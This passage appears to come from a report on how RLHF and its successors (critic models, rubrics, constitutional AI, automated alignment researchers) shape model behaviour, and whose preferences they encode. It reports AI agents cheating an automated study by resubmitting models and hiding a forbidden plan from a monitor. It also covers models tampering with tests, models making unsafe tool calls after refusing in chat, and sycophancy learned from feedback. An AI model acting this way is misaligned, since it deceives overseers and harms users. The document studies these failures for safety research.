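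The size of the effect is therefore a poor guide to what happens at a large AI company. But the repaired experiment gave the reward model all the evidence it needed, so it does not show what happens when evidence is missing or too hard to follow. Together, the two experiments suggest that the same training can teach a model to be right or merely to be convincing, depending largely on what the judge can check.

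### What better practice can fix

In the cases of the robot's hidden hand and the missing passages, the judge lacked information that somebody could have supplied. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, class this as a tractable problem, meaning that developers can deal with it by doing RLHF better. They also class careless mistakes, unrepresentative annotators and annotators who deliberately corrupt the data as tractable.

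Casper and colleagues call a problem fundamental if solving it would take a method other than RLHF. One such problem is that people judge difficult work badly even when they have all the information. The paper cites Saunders and colleagues (2022), whose evaluators missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries despite having unlimited time. Another problem is that a model can mislead its evaluators, because it is rewarded for their approval rather than for the quality they are trying to judge. Casper and colleagues also count the trade-off between the cost and quality of feedback as fundamental, because budgets are always limited.

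They acknowledge that the boundary is not sharp. Longer deadlines and better-qualified annotators would reduce errors on difficult tasks but not eliminate them. For fundamental problems, they recommend either avoiding RLHF or adding other safeguards. Most methods developers have tried since then change who or what does the judging and leave the rest of the training much the same.

### Models that point out mistakes

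People may recognise a mistake when somebody points it out, even if they would never have found it themselves. OpenAI used this idea in CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that takes a question and an answer containing code, quotes the parts of the answer that appear faulty and explains what is wrong with them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes its training.

Annotators have difficulty rewarding a good critique if they do not know what is wrong with the code. The researchers therefore had annotators insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The annotators also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing which bug a good critique should mention. The researchers used these rankings to train the critic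 through RLHF.

For comparison, people from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data also wrote critiques. They had a median of five years' Python programming experience and took about 50 minutes per answer. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than they did. On code with errors that ChatGPT itself had made, annotators preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training tasks that annotators had rated "flawless", and most of those tasks did not involve code.

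CriticGPT's main weakness is that it reports bugs that do not exist. Longer critiques catch more real bugs and also contain more imaginary ones. To control this, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model score + λ × number of passages criticised.

Developers can choose how many false alarms to accept by adjusting λ, a setting that makes critiques longer as it increases. Another remedy is to have people edit CriticGPT's critiques. Annotators who did this caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false alarms. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people with CriticGPT's help outperformed those without it 60% of the time. OpenAI was then starting to use such critics in its annotation work.

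Inserted bugs are a convenient test because their locations are known. A mistaken assumption that runs through a long answer is harder to point to, and people may also find it harder to tell whether a criticism of it is justified.

DeepSeek took the idea further in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) by training a critic model to find errors in mathematical proofs. Experts first graded a set of proofs, and the critic learned to match their grades. A second model then checked whether the errors the critic reported were real, which addresses CriticGPT's weakness. By the last rounds of training, DeepSeek no longer used human grades for new proofs, though it still compared samples of the automatic grades with experts' judgements.

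Debate is a related method in which two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues tested it on questions about stories that the judges had not read. People chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. However, the debaters could quote from the story and a program confirmed that the quotations were genuine, and few real disputes have such a reliable source of facts.

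### Rubrics written by experts

A developer can ask experts to write a rubric, a list of what a good answer to each question must contain, and then have a model check answers against it. This way, experts don't have to judge every answer. OpenAI's HealthBench, a test released in 2025, has 5,000 conversations about health and more than 48,000 criteria written by 262 doctors. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and an answer's score is its total points divided by the highest possible total.

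Here is an invented rubric for a user who reports sudden chest pain, applied to one answer:

| Criterion | Points | Does the answer do this? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance | 10 | Yes |
| Asks how long the pain has lasted | 5 | No |
| Uses plain language | 3 | Yes |
| Suggests driving to hospital alone | −8 | Yes |

The answer earns 5 of 18 possible points, or 28%. Fluency and a caring tone earn no points unless a criterion mentions them. Checking one criterion is also much easier than judging the whole answer. OpenAI found that its grading model matched doctors' judgements of whether an answer met a criterion roughly as well as doctors matched one another's.

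The same scores can serve as rewards in training. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), researchers at Scale AI had a model write rubrics guided by experts' reference answers, then trained a small model on the resulting scores. The small model did up to about 30% better (in relative terms) on HealthBench than one trained on a judge's overall marks.

With rubrics, people decide the criteria for a good answer instead of judging the answers themselves. This works well when an expert can say in advance what matters. But a rubric cannot penalise an error nobody anticipated, and a model trained heavily on rubrics may learn to mention everything that could plausibly earn a point. Rubrics also don't help with questions that no expert can answer.

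### Models that apply written principles

Writing a separate rubric for every question is expensive. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic gave its model a short set of general principles, such as choosing the less harmful response, and had the model apply them. Training had two stages. In the first, the model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticised each answer using one of the principles, and rewrote it. Anthropic then used supervised learning to fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers.

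In the second stage, the model compared pairs of answers using a principle drawn at random from the list. Its choices supplied about 183,000 preference comparisons on harmlessness, while crowdworkers still supplied about 135,000 on helpfulness. The rest was ordinary RLHF with a reward model. When the judging model reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were often close to 0% or 100%, so Anthropic restricted them to between 40% and 60%. This kept the reward model from learning exaggerated differences.

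Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human comparisons of harmlessness, at a similar level of helpfulness. It also explained its objections, whereas the earlier assistant had tended to evade the question. But AI feedback can be overoptimised too. With too much training, the model began to add stock phrases to its replies, such as assuring users that they were valued and cared for.

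Google researchers compared human and AI feedback in a 2023 paper on reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. People preferred summaries from the model trained on AI feedback to those from a supervised baseline 71% of the time, and the figure for the model trained on human feedback was 73%. They had no clear preference between the two feedback-trained models. In a test of harmlessness, 88% of replies from the model trained on AI feedback were rated harmless, compared with 76% from the one trained on human feedback. The researchers estimated that AI judgements cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

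Both studies relied on people to show that the AI judge was good, which was possible because people can judge a short summary or a rude reply. The same test would not reveal whether the judge was mistaken on tasks where people cannot tell which answer is right. The best evidence for AI feedback therefore comes from tasks that people could judge without it, though it still saves a lot of money.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, introduced in December 2024 for its o-series reasoning models, teaches the model the rules themselves. OpenAI gives a model the safety policy along with a prompt, and the model writes out reasoning that refers to the policy before answering. A judge model that also has the policy selects the best examples. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and uses these examples for supervised fine-tuning, so that the model learns to recall the policy. In the reinforcement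 learning stage, the judge scores the answer without seeing the reasoning, because rewarding the reasoning directly might teach the model to write reasoning that looks good to the judge.

No annotator writes the answers or the reasoning. OpenAI reported that the method made its models harder to manipulate into giving harmful answers and less likely to refuse harmless requests. The method is only as good as the policy and the judge, so people still have to write the rules, decide who has a say in them, and check how the judge applies them to difficult cases.

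### Rewards from automatic checks

Some tasks need no human judge because a program can check a mathematical answer or test a piece of code. The simplest verifiable reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so an answer gets no extra reward for sounding charming or confident.

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* paper of January 2025 describes R1-Zero, which started from a base model and learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, with rewards for correct answers and for following a set format. Its score on a mathematics competition for American school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model at this stage because it feared R1-Zero would learn to exploit one.

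Automatic checks made DeepSeek's model good at mathematics, but its reasoning was often hard to read and mixed several languages. For the released version, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on readable examples. It later added reward models trained on preferences to make the model more helpful and less harmful in general use.

Wen and colleagues also found that when they rewarded their models for correct answers instead of using the flawed rewards, the models became more accurate, and evaluators mistook the remaining wrong answers for correct ones much less often.

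How much a check helps depends on how many wrong answers it lets through. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly 10% of the time, and another 5% of its programs are wrong but pass the available tests. The formula for the best possible model under a KL penalty, with a β of 0.2, gives the following:

| Program | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 64% |
| Wrong but passes | 5% | 32% |
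| Fails | 85% | 4% |

The pass rate rises from 15% to 96%, but a third of the programs that pass are still wrong. More training would not help, because correct and incorrect programs that pass earn the same reward, so their ratio stays at two to one. The developer needs better tests. The programming task of Wen and colleagues is an extreme case of this problem, because its reward used only the two easiest tests.

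When a program checks a model's answers, people use their judgement to choose the problems, write the tests and decide what counts as success. A model can still reach the right answer to a mathematical problem through faulty reasoning, or write code that passes every test but is impossible to maintain. Some models tamper with the tests. Many requests, such as those for advice on a difficult letter, have no answer that a program could check.

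### Can models do the alignment research?

Someone still has to devise the training methods that use these rewards. In 2026, Anthropic began testing whether models could take over some of that work. That March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduces failures such as sycophancy and political bias with little human help. An agent here is a model that plans and carries out a series of steps, such as running experiments.

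In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published in April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to find ways of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The weaker model stands in for a person supervising a more capable system. The agents did better than human researchers on this task. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presents the work as part of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise models that outperform their supervisors.

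*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the largest study, followed in August. Another version (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) has a narrower title that describes the results better, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The researchers chose ten kinds of failure, including sycophancy, deception and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), and selected three to five public tests for each.

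Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings before trying again. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or to use the test questions. For each test, the program measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

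share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

It then combined the tests by taking the geometric mean of these shares, which penalizes uneven improvement. Shares of 90%, 90% and 1% have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of 20%. It also rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

According to Anthropic, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Models trained with these methods also beat the untrained models on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Results also improved on almost every comparison in Petri, a tool that uses one model to try to provoke bad behaviour from another over several turns of conversation.

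Annotators had no part in this training. About 74% of the methods used answers generated by the model being trained, often sorted by simple rules. For power seeking, 95% of them used preference optimisation, mostly DPO. The training still used techniques developed for human comparisons, but a program supplied the comparisons.

### The comparison with human researchers

Anthropic also collected ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. They had up to eight hours to develop a method and covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of work.

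Chen and colleagues make clear that the comparison was uneven. The agents could test and improve their methods, but the researchers had to submit theirs untested. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods have scores with random errors of about 3 points, the highest score will exceed that method's true score by about 8 points through luck alone. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct contest. They suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

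Anthropic reports in its summary that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for people. This comparison needs care because the 20% is an average over six people's proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, which must therefore have closed roughly 60% to 70% of the gap.

An agent costs about $4 an hour in computing charges for the model, while a researcher costs $150. But five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, excluding the training hardware, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time. Much of the agents' advantage comes from the number of ideas they can try.

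In a further experiment, closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The best of more than 50 attempts, made over about 60 hours, closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. That attempt used about 2,400 examples, whereas Meta had collected 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2. This comparison overstates the saving, because the 2,400 examples targeted only the ten failures in the test and the early version had already had some training with alignment in mind. The researchers also did not check whether the improvements would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

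### Errors that nobody notices

Automated research brings back the original problem, because people now have to judge the research. Another Claude Opus 4.8 monitored the agents and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of the 39, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Others copied the format of a test into the training data or concealed a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the count includes only cheating that the monitor caught. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying very hard to hide it.

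In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute expect problems even from agents that aren't trying to deceive anyone. They start by distinguishing crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Crisp tasks, such as checking whether a program passes its tests, have clear criteria for success. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding whether a set of test results means that a new model is safe, are ones on which experts can reasonably disagree and people's judgement can be systematically wrong.

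If agents learn such work from human approval, training will remove only the errors that reviewers notice. The agents may also make mistakes that reviewers do not look for because a human colleague would not make them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under examination that it is being tested.

Different studies may also make the same error. Suppose five studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly finding a model safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 1 in 100,000. If all five rest on the same assumption and are wrong only when it is, the chance is still 10%. Agents that run on the same model are more likely to share assumptions with each other and with a monitor built from that model. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate or similar methods can yet deal with this, because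 these methods have no good way of combining evidence whose errors are related.

This argument is about future research more than it is a criticism of the August study. Chen and colleagues cite it, and it is part of the reason they chose failures that already had tests. It still limits how far their results extend. An agent can improve a score on a sycophancy test, but somebody else has to decide whether the test measures the sycophancy that matters and what to do about failures that have no test.

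### Why companies still employ annotators

By 2026, models can write criticisms, apply rules, compare answers and even propose training methods. But OpenAI's annotation projects can still involve more than 10,000 contractors, and Zeng and colleagues still describe preference data as the choices of human annotators. In their account, a strong model sometimes writes the demonstrations or judges the finished system.

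The two developments are compatible. A test can check a calculation, but whether a reply is patronising depends on how people react to it. OpenAI's contractors on Project Lily assess roughly that kind of reaction. Specialists do different work, such as writing problems and rubrics or correcting a model's reasoning. Cheaper AI judges may increase demand for specialists, because each new judge has to be checked against some reliable human judgements. Those judgements are hardest to obtain for the tasks on which companies would most like to rely on AI judges.

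## Whose idea of a sensible answer does the model learn?

A model trained on human feedback learns the preferences of the particular people who gave it, however careful they are. Ouyang and colleagues say in the InstructGPT paper that they aligned GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and themselves, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". Who belongs to that group hardly matters when the task is to check whether a program runs, but it matters a lot when a user asks about abortion or wants comfort after a death.

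### The people behind InstructGPT

Of the 19 annotators who answered OpenAI's survey, about three quarters were under 35, and none were 65 or older. Just over half described themselves as Southeast Asian and about a third as white. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest national groups, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%. Nearly nine in ten annotators had a university degree. With so few replies, one person can shift these figures by 5 points, but the group clearly did not resemble the population of any one country.

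The annotators' backgrounds may have mattered less than these figures suggest, because the annotators followed OpenAI's guidelines and OpenAI had selected them partly for agreeing with its researchers. Ouyang and colleagues say that OpenAI's customers also influenced the model, because it was trained on their prompts. A customer may want its product to keep people online for as long as possible, which those people may not want. OpenAI had admitted most of these customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, so they came disproportionately from the company's networks.

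To save money, OpenAI usually had only one annotator judge each comparison, so the data rarely showed where annotators would have disagreed.

### Whose views do models reflect?

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to American opinion polls with those of 60 US demographic groups. The models' answers differed from the groups' about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers differ on climate change. Some models trained on human feedback leaned to the left, and the models poorly reflected the views of some groups, including people over 65. The models are now several generations old, and the polls covered only the United States.

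Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. These included 300 people in the United Kingdom and 300 in the United States, with each group roughly matching its country's census. Participants first described how an AI model should behave. They then talked with 21 models, sometimes about their own values or controversial subjects, and scored the replies.

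The participants largely agreed that replies should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of each at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed about whether a model should reflect their own values, with an average rating of 54 and answers spread widely on both sides. People's stated general preferences also correlated only weakly with the reasons they gave for choosing a particular reply. The sample was unusually broad for this field, but everyone in it spoke English, and it still leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

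The largest of these studies, Meta's *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips, and chose between replies that expressed different values. The researchers scored the choices on two scales from research on world values. One runs from religion and tradition to reason and social change, and the other from economic and physical security to individual autonomy.

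People in every country varied widely on both scales. But when 21 leading models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their scores fell on the side of reason and autonomy. Only 41% of people scored at or above the models' minimum on both scales. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and in Hindi some moved towards tradition and security.

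This comparison is a little uneven. People chose from replies that the researchers had deliberately made different, whereas the models wrote their own replies, which another model, GPT-4o, classified. The study does not show that annotators caused the lean, which could also come from the pretraining text, the demonstrations or the companies' own rules. But the gap is large, and all 21 models lean in the same direction.

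### Preferences that no comparison can reveal

This uniformity makes the lean hard to correct, because annotators can choose only from the answers they are shown. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers four secular replies, a religious annotator has to pick one of them, and the reward model gets no data on what she would have preferred. When replies were sampled separately, as is usual, only 15% of sets of four contained at least one traditional reply.

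As a remedy, the researchers asked one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values", all at once, so that each could differ from the others. The share of sets with a traditional reply rose to 60%. They then trained models to favour each kind of value in turn. Models trained on these varied answers beat the originals about 70% to 90% of the time, while those trained on separately sampled answers won barely more often than chance, even when the answers came from 21 different models. GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers for training and scored the results, so these figures show that a model can learn such preferences from varied answers, but they don't measure how satisfied people would be with it.

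Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect Community Alignment, the dataset in which annotators showed little preference for agreeable replies. They compare it with two earlier public datasets, one of which is Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness (HH):

| | Anthropic HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
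| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Typical comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

The last row matters most for studying disagreement, because when ten people judge the same answers, a developer can see whether they split nine to one or five to five.

### What pooling does to a minority

Suppose a developer does have this information, and finds that 60% of people prefer answer A to a prompt and 40% prefer answer B. One reward model has to fit all of them. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the two scores is

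r_A − r_B = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405.

The gap stays the same whether the minority finds A slightly worse or deeply offensive, because a comparison records only which answer somebody chose.

Now suppose the starting model gives the two answers equally often. For the best possible model under a KL penalty with weight β, the ratio of A to B becomes e^(0.405/β):

| β | A | B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
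| 1 | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 2.25 |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 58 |
| 0.02 | Practically 100% | Practically 0% | 640 million |

With β at 1, the model happens to reproduce the split among the annotators. At 0.1, it gives A about 58 times as often as B, so the two people in five who prefer B almost never get it. Real training may not skew the answers this much, but a developer who chooses β also decides, perhaps without noticing, how often the model gives the answer the minority prefers.

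Following the majority may be reasonable if everyone cares roughly the same amount. But suppose the majority values A at 0.6 and B at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the minority values A at 0 and B at 1. Always giving B would produce an average value of 0.70, but the model trained with β at 0.1 produces only 0.37.

### How far can pooling fall short?

In practice, comparisons do contain some information about strength of feeling, because people who barely care will choose less consistently. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, build this into a mathematical model. Each person has their own values for the answers, between 0 and 1, and picks A over B with probability

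σ(s × (value of A − value of B)).

The number s measures how sharply choices follow values. (The paper calls it β, but it has nothing to do with the KL penalty.)

In the example above, if s is 5, the majority picks A only 62% of the time, while the minority almost always picks B. A wins 38% of all comparisons, so the reward model correctly scores B higher. If s is 20, the majority picks A 88% of the time, even though it only slightly prefers A. A then wins 53% of comparisons, so the reward model scores A higher, although A is worse on average.

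Gölz and colleagues measure the loss as distortion, which is the highest average value any permitted model could achieve divided by the average value the trained model does achieve. A distortion of 2 means that people get half of what they could have had. They prove that if each person supplies a single comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (s/2) × (1 + e^(−s))/(1 − e^(−s)).

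The proof uses a small minority that loves one answer and a majority that slightly prefers all the others. The minority is just large enough that every answer wins exactly half of its comparisons. The minority's favourite has the highest average value, but the developer can't learn this from the comparisons, however many they collect.

RLHF can do worse than this limit. Without a KL penalty, it ends up choosing the answer that wins the largest share of its comparisons, and its distortion can be as high as D² at most:

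| s | Limit for any method, D | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL penalty, D² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

Keeping the model close to its starting point can make the distortion much worse, so that it grows exponentially in s. Suppose most people love answer C, like A a little and see no value in B, while a tiny minority loves only B. Nearly all the comparisons set A or B against C. Both usually lose, but the minority's votes can give B slightly more wins than A, so B gets a higher score than A. If the starting model hardly ever writes C, training cannot make C common without breaking the KL limit. Training therefore favors B over A, even though only the tiny minority wants B.

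These results are for the worst possible populations, with unlimited comparisons and a single prompt, so they don't show how much ChatGPT's users lose. The exponential result also requires the compared answers to differ greatly from what the starting model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the two match. InstructGPT was probably closer to a match, since most of its comparisons were between answers from models that had only had supervised fine-tuning.

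A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the limit D exactly, with or without a KL constraint. Its target is a model whose answers would win at least half of their comparisons with any other permitted model's answers. This is a better guarantee for the average, but it does not protect minorities. In the 60/40 example without a KL constraint, Nash learning would give A every time.

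### Three roles for an annotator

Whether the 40% have a grievance depends on what the developer was asking them to do. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about some fact, including the fact of what a community believes. Or they may have authority to decide, as representatives of the public. Each role calls for different people and a different response when they disagree:

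| Role | Whom to recruit | How to check their work | What to do about disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Compare it with the designers' own answers | Treat it as error |
| Evidence about an objective fact | People with relevant knowledge | See whether annotators agree | Usually take the majority's verdict |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | Neither of these checks | Record the split |
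| Authority | A random, representative sample | Neither of these checks | Settle it by a fair procedure |

If the question is whether a reply follows OpenAI's rule on emojis, the 40% have misread the rule, or the rule is unclear. If it is whether a dose of medicine is safe, the judgment of a doctor in the minority should count for more than that of several laypeople in the majority. If it is whether a joke is offensive, the answer is that people are split 60/40. If it is whether a model should take sides in a political dispute, the developer needs a decision that the losing side can accept. A majority vote may be enough, especially if the losing side wins on other questions, but Coyne notes that some philosophers doubt this.

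By this account, the InstructGPT annotators were extending their designers' judgement, while Anthropic's early crowdworkers, who decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, were providing evidence. Coyne sees the authority role in "jury learning", a 2022 method by Gordon and colleagues in which a developer states which groups should decide a case and in what proportions.

Developers create problems when they give annotators conflicting roles. For example, it makes little sense to recruit a representative sample and then dismiss people for disagreeing with the company. Vague instructions cause a similar problem. Coyne points out that InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but weren't told whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own standards.

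The authority role is the hardest to defend, as nobody elected the annotators and the company pays them. Coyne replies that governments also set up independent agencies and then accept their decisions. The comparison is partly sound, but a government agency usually has a legal basis that makes it hard to ignore. A company could present its annotators as the voice of the public while keeping control of the questions, the guidelines and the final model. Coyne warns that this could make the company seem less responsible for harm than it is.

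### Rules written by the company

One response is for the company to state openly what it wants. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models are public documents that describe how each company intends its models to behave. Outsiders can read such a document, object to a passage and point out when a model breaks it, which they cannot do with a reward model because its preferences exist only as billions of parameters. Coyne adds that a company has a legitimate interest in the style of its product, and that it is useful to know who is responsible when something goes wrong.

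The main objection to written rules is that they let a few people at a private company decide how models treat controversial subjects for hundreds of millions of users. The rules also leave a lot open. Coyne argues that when a model applies a principle such as "choose the less harmful reply", its understanding of "harmful" comes from its training text. The meaning of the company's rule in a particular case therefore depends on that text. Publishing the rules is still worth doing, but it lets people see the company's choices without giving them a say.

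### Asking the public

Companies can also ask people what the rules should be. In a collective alignment exercise reported in 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec. They largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI revised some of the passages where they did not. Collective Constitutional AI, a 2024 method, goes further by having members of the public choose the principles the model applies. In Coyne's terms, the model then extends the judgement of a representative group instead of the company's.

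Public input is a good way to find rules that seem obvious to people inside a company but strange to people outside it. It also gives controversial rules some legitimacy if the sample is representative and the company has to respond to the result. OpenAI's exercise informed the company more than it gave the public control over the rules, because OpenAI wrote the original document and decided which changes to adopt. A thousand people spread over many countries is also too small a sample to show much about the views of most groups within those countries.

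The public's answers may be as unstable as annotators' ratings. A company could screen them for consistency, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend for annotators, but it could also misuse the screening to discard views it finds inconvenient. Giving people time and information before they answer would probably improve the result more than removing the least consistent respondents.

### Several reward models

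A developer can avoid some pooling of judgements by training separate reward models for different groups of people or for different qualities. Coyne favours separating the qualities, so that experts judge facts, a representative sample judges offensiveness and the company judges style. Separate judgements also make the trade-offs easier to see, because a single score doesn't show whether an answer lost for being wrong or for being rude.

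Somebody must still decide how much each reward model counts. One proposal is to do the best for whichever group is worst off. In the 60/40 example, the model would give A about 45% of the time, which leaves both groups with a value of about 0.55. That is far better for the minority than the pooled model, which leaves them with 0.02, and only slightly worse for the majority. But always giving B would raise the average to 0.70 and leave the majority at 0.50. There is no technical reason to prefer one of these outcomes. Both calculations also assume that the developer can measure how much different people care on a common scale, which comparisons alone do not provide.

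Ouyang and colleagues suggested letting groups with different values use different models, but noted that these models could still affect everyone else. For instance, one group could use its model to write political propaganda that other people read. Each model would also need enough data, which is hardest to obtain for small minorities, and a person may belong to several groups that disagree.

### A different answer for each person

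Personalisation takes this idea to its limit. If a model knows which users prefer A and which prefer B, it can give each of them the answer they want, and nobody has to lose the vote. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested how well this works by inviting the PRISM participants back two years later. The 530 who took part came from 52 countries. Each talked to four models without knowing which was which:

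- an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters
- a Llama model whose prompt contained a description of the participant
- the 8-billion-parameter model after DPO on everyone's PRISM preferences pooled together
- a personalised version, trained in a similar way but with a short learned code for each participant.

The personalised version builds each code from a set of components that all participants share, so it can learn from people with similar tastes. Part of its training uses a generic code, which it then uses for new users.

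Participants preferred both fine-tuned models to the other two, but the personalised one was only marginally better than the one trained on pooled preferences. This is encouraging for pooling across a diverse group. The gap may be small because people who ask similar questions often want similar answers, so a pooled model can adapt to the prompt without knowing the user. Personalisation might also do better with more data per person and more varied answers. PRISM contains about 19 comparisons for a typical participant, and Zhang and colleagues found that its candidate answers differed too little to teach a model about basic differences in values.

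Both kinds of fine-tuning made the models wordier, more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Participants rewarded these traits in conversations that lasted a few minutes, and Kirk and colleagues warn that the long-term effects may be harmful. Personalisation is not the only cause, since the pooled model changed in the same way, but a model that learns what each user likes to hear has more opportunities to please them at the expense of accuracy. It could also give people with different politics different accounts of the same facts. This is a good reason to limit personalisation to matters such as tone, detail and advice that depends on the user's own values.

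Developers who hope to test personalisation with simulated users instead of people will have to be careful. When Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, the simulated users ranked the four models in roughly the same order as the real participants had. But they predicted individual choices far less accurately than the consistency of people's own choices would allow, and they talked about different subjects.

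The real participants were more willing to tell a model their preferences than to let it infer them from their demographics, chat history or psychological profile. Asking users for their preferences also lets them request frank criticism, which a model might not infer from the replies they enjoyed.

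## Does the behaviour hold in situations nobody rated?

Annotators judge only a sample of the situations a model will encounter. InstructGPT's customers mostly wanted help with writing, and the model could respond only with text. By July 2026, OpenAI was running agents that used computers for days at a time. Annotators could not have judged most of the situations these agents would encounter, so the agents' behaviour depended on how far their training carried over to new situations.

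### Code and other languages

InstructGPT's training data contained very few instructions about computer code or in languages other than English, yet Ouyang and colleagues found that the model could summarise and answer questions about code, and sometimes follow instructions in other languages. They took this as a sign that it had generalised the notion of following instructions. The evidence is encouraging but informal, because it comes from trying out examples.

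Following instructions is also only part of what developers want, since InstructGPT followed instructions to be offensive as well.

A set of comparisons usually fits several rules that a model could learn. Suppose annotators reward a model for declining to explain how to forge a prescription. The model may learn not to help with forgery, or it may learn only to write a refusal when somebody asks for that kind of text. Both rules produce the same replies in a chat, so annotators cannot tell which one the model learned by comparing written replies. The rules lead to different behaviour once the model can use a pharmacy's computer system.

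### Refusing in words and acting anyway

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested for this difference with 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request had a version for ordinary chat and versions in which the model could also call tools, such as one that changes a student's grade. A program checked every tool call against a list of 20 forbidden actions.

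The five open models tested, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, refused between 44% and 76% of the harmful requests in chat. When tools were available, they made unsafe calls on 10% to 52% of the requests they had refused in chat. The 10% rate is weak evidence of safer behaviour, because that model called a tool on only 11% of all harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

With neutral instructions, the models made unsafe calls on 8% to 63% of the requests they had refused in chat. Explicit safety reminders in the system prompt lowered this range to 3% to 39%. As with GPT-3, the models could behave somewhat better when prompted, but did not do so by default.

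Some of the gap may come from wording, since the tool versions of the requests name the tools. The models are also much weaker than the leading ones of 2026. But Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, had already found a similar gap with a separate set of requests. They point out that a forbidden tool call may do irreversible damage as soon as it runs, while people can filter or ignore harmful text.

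### Anthropic's blackmail test

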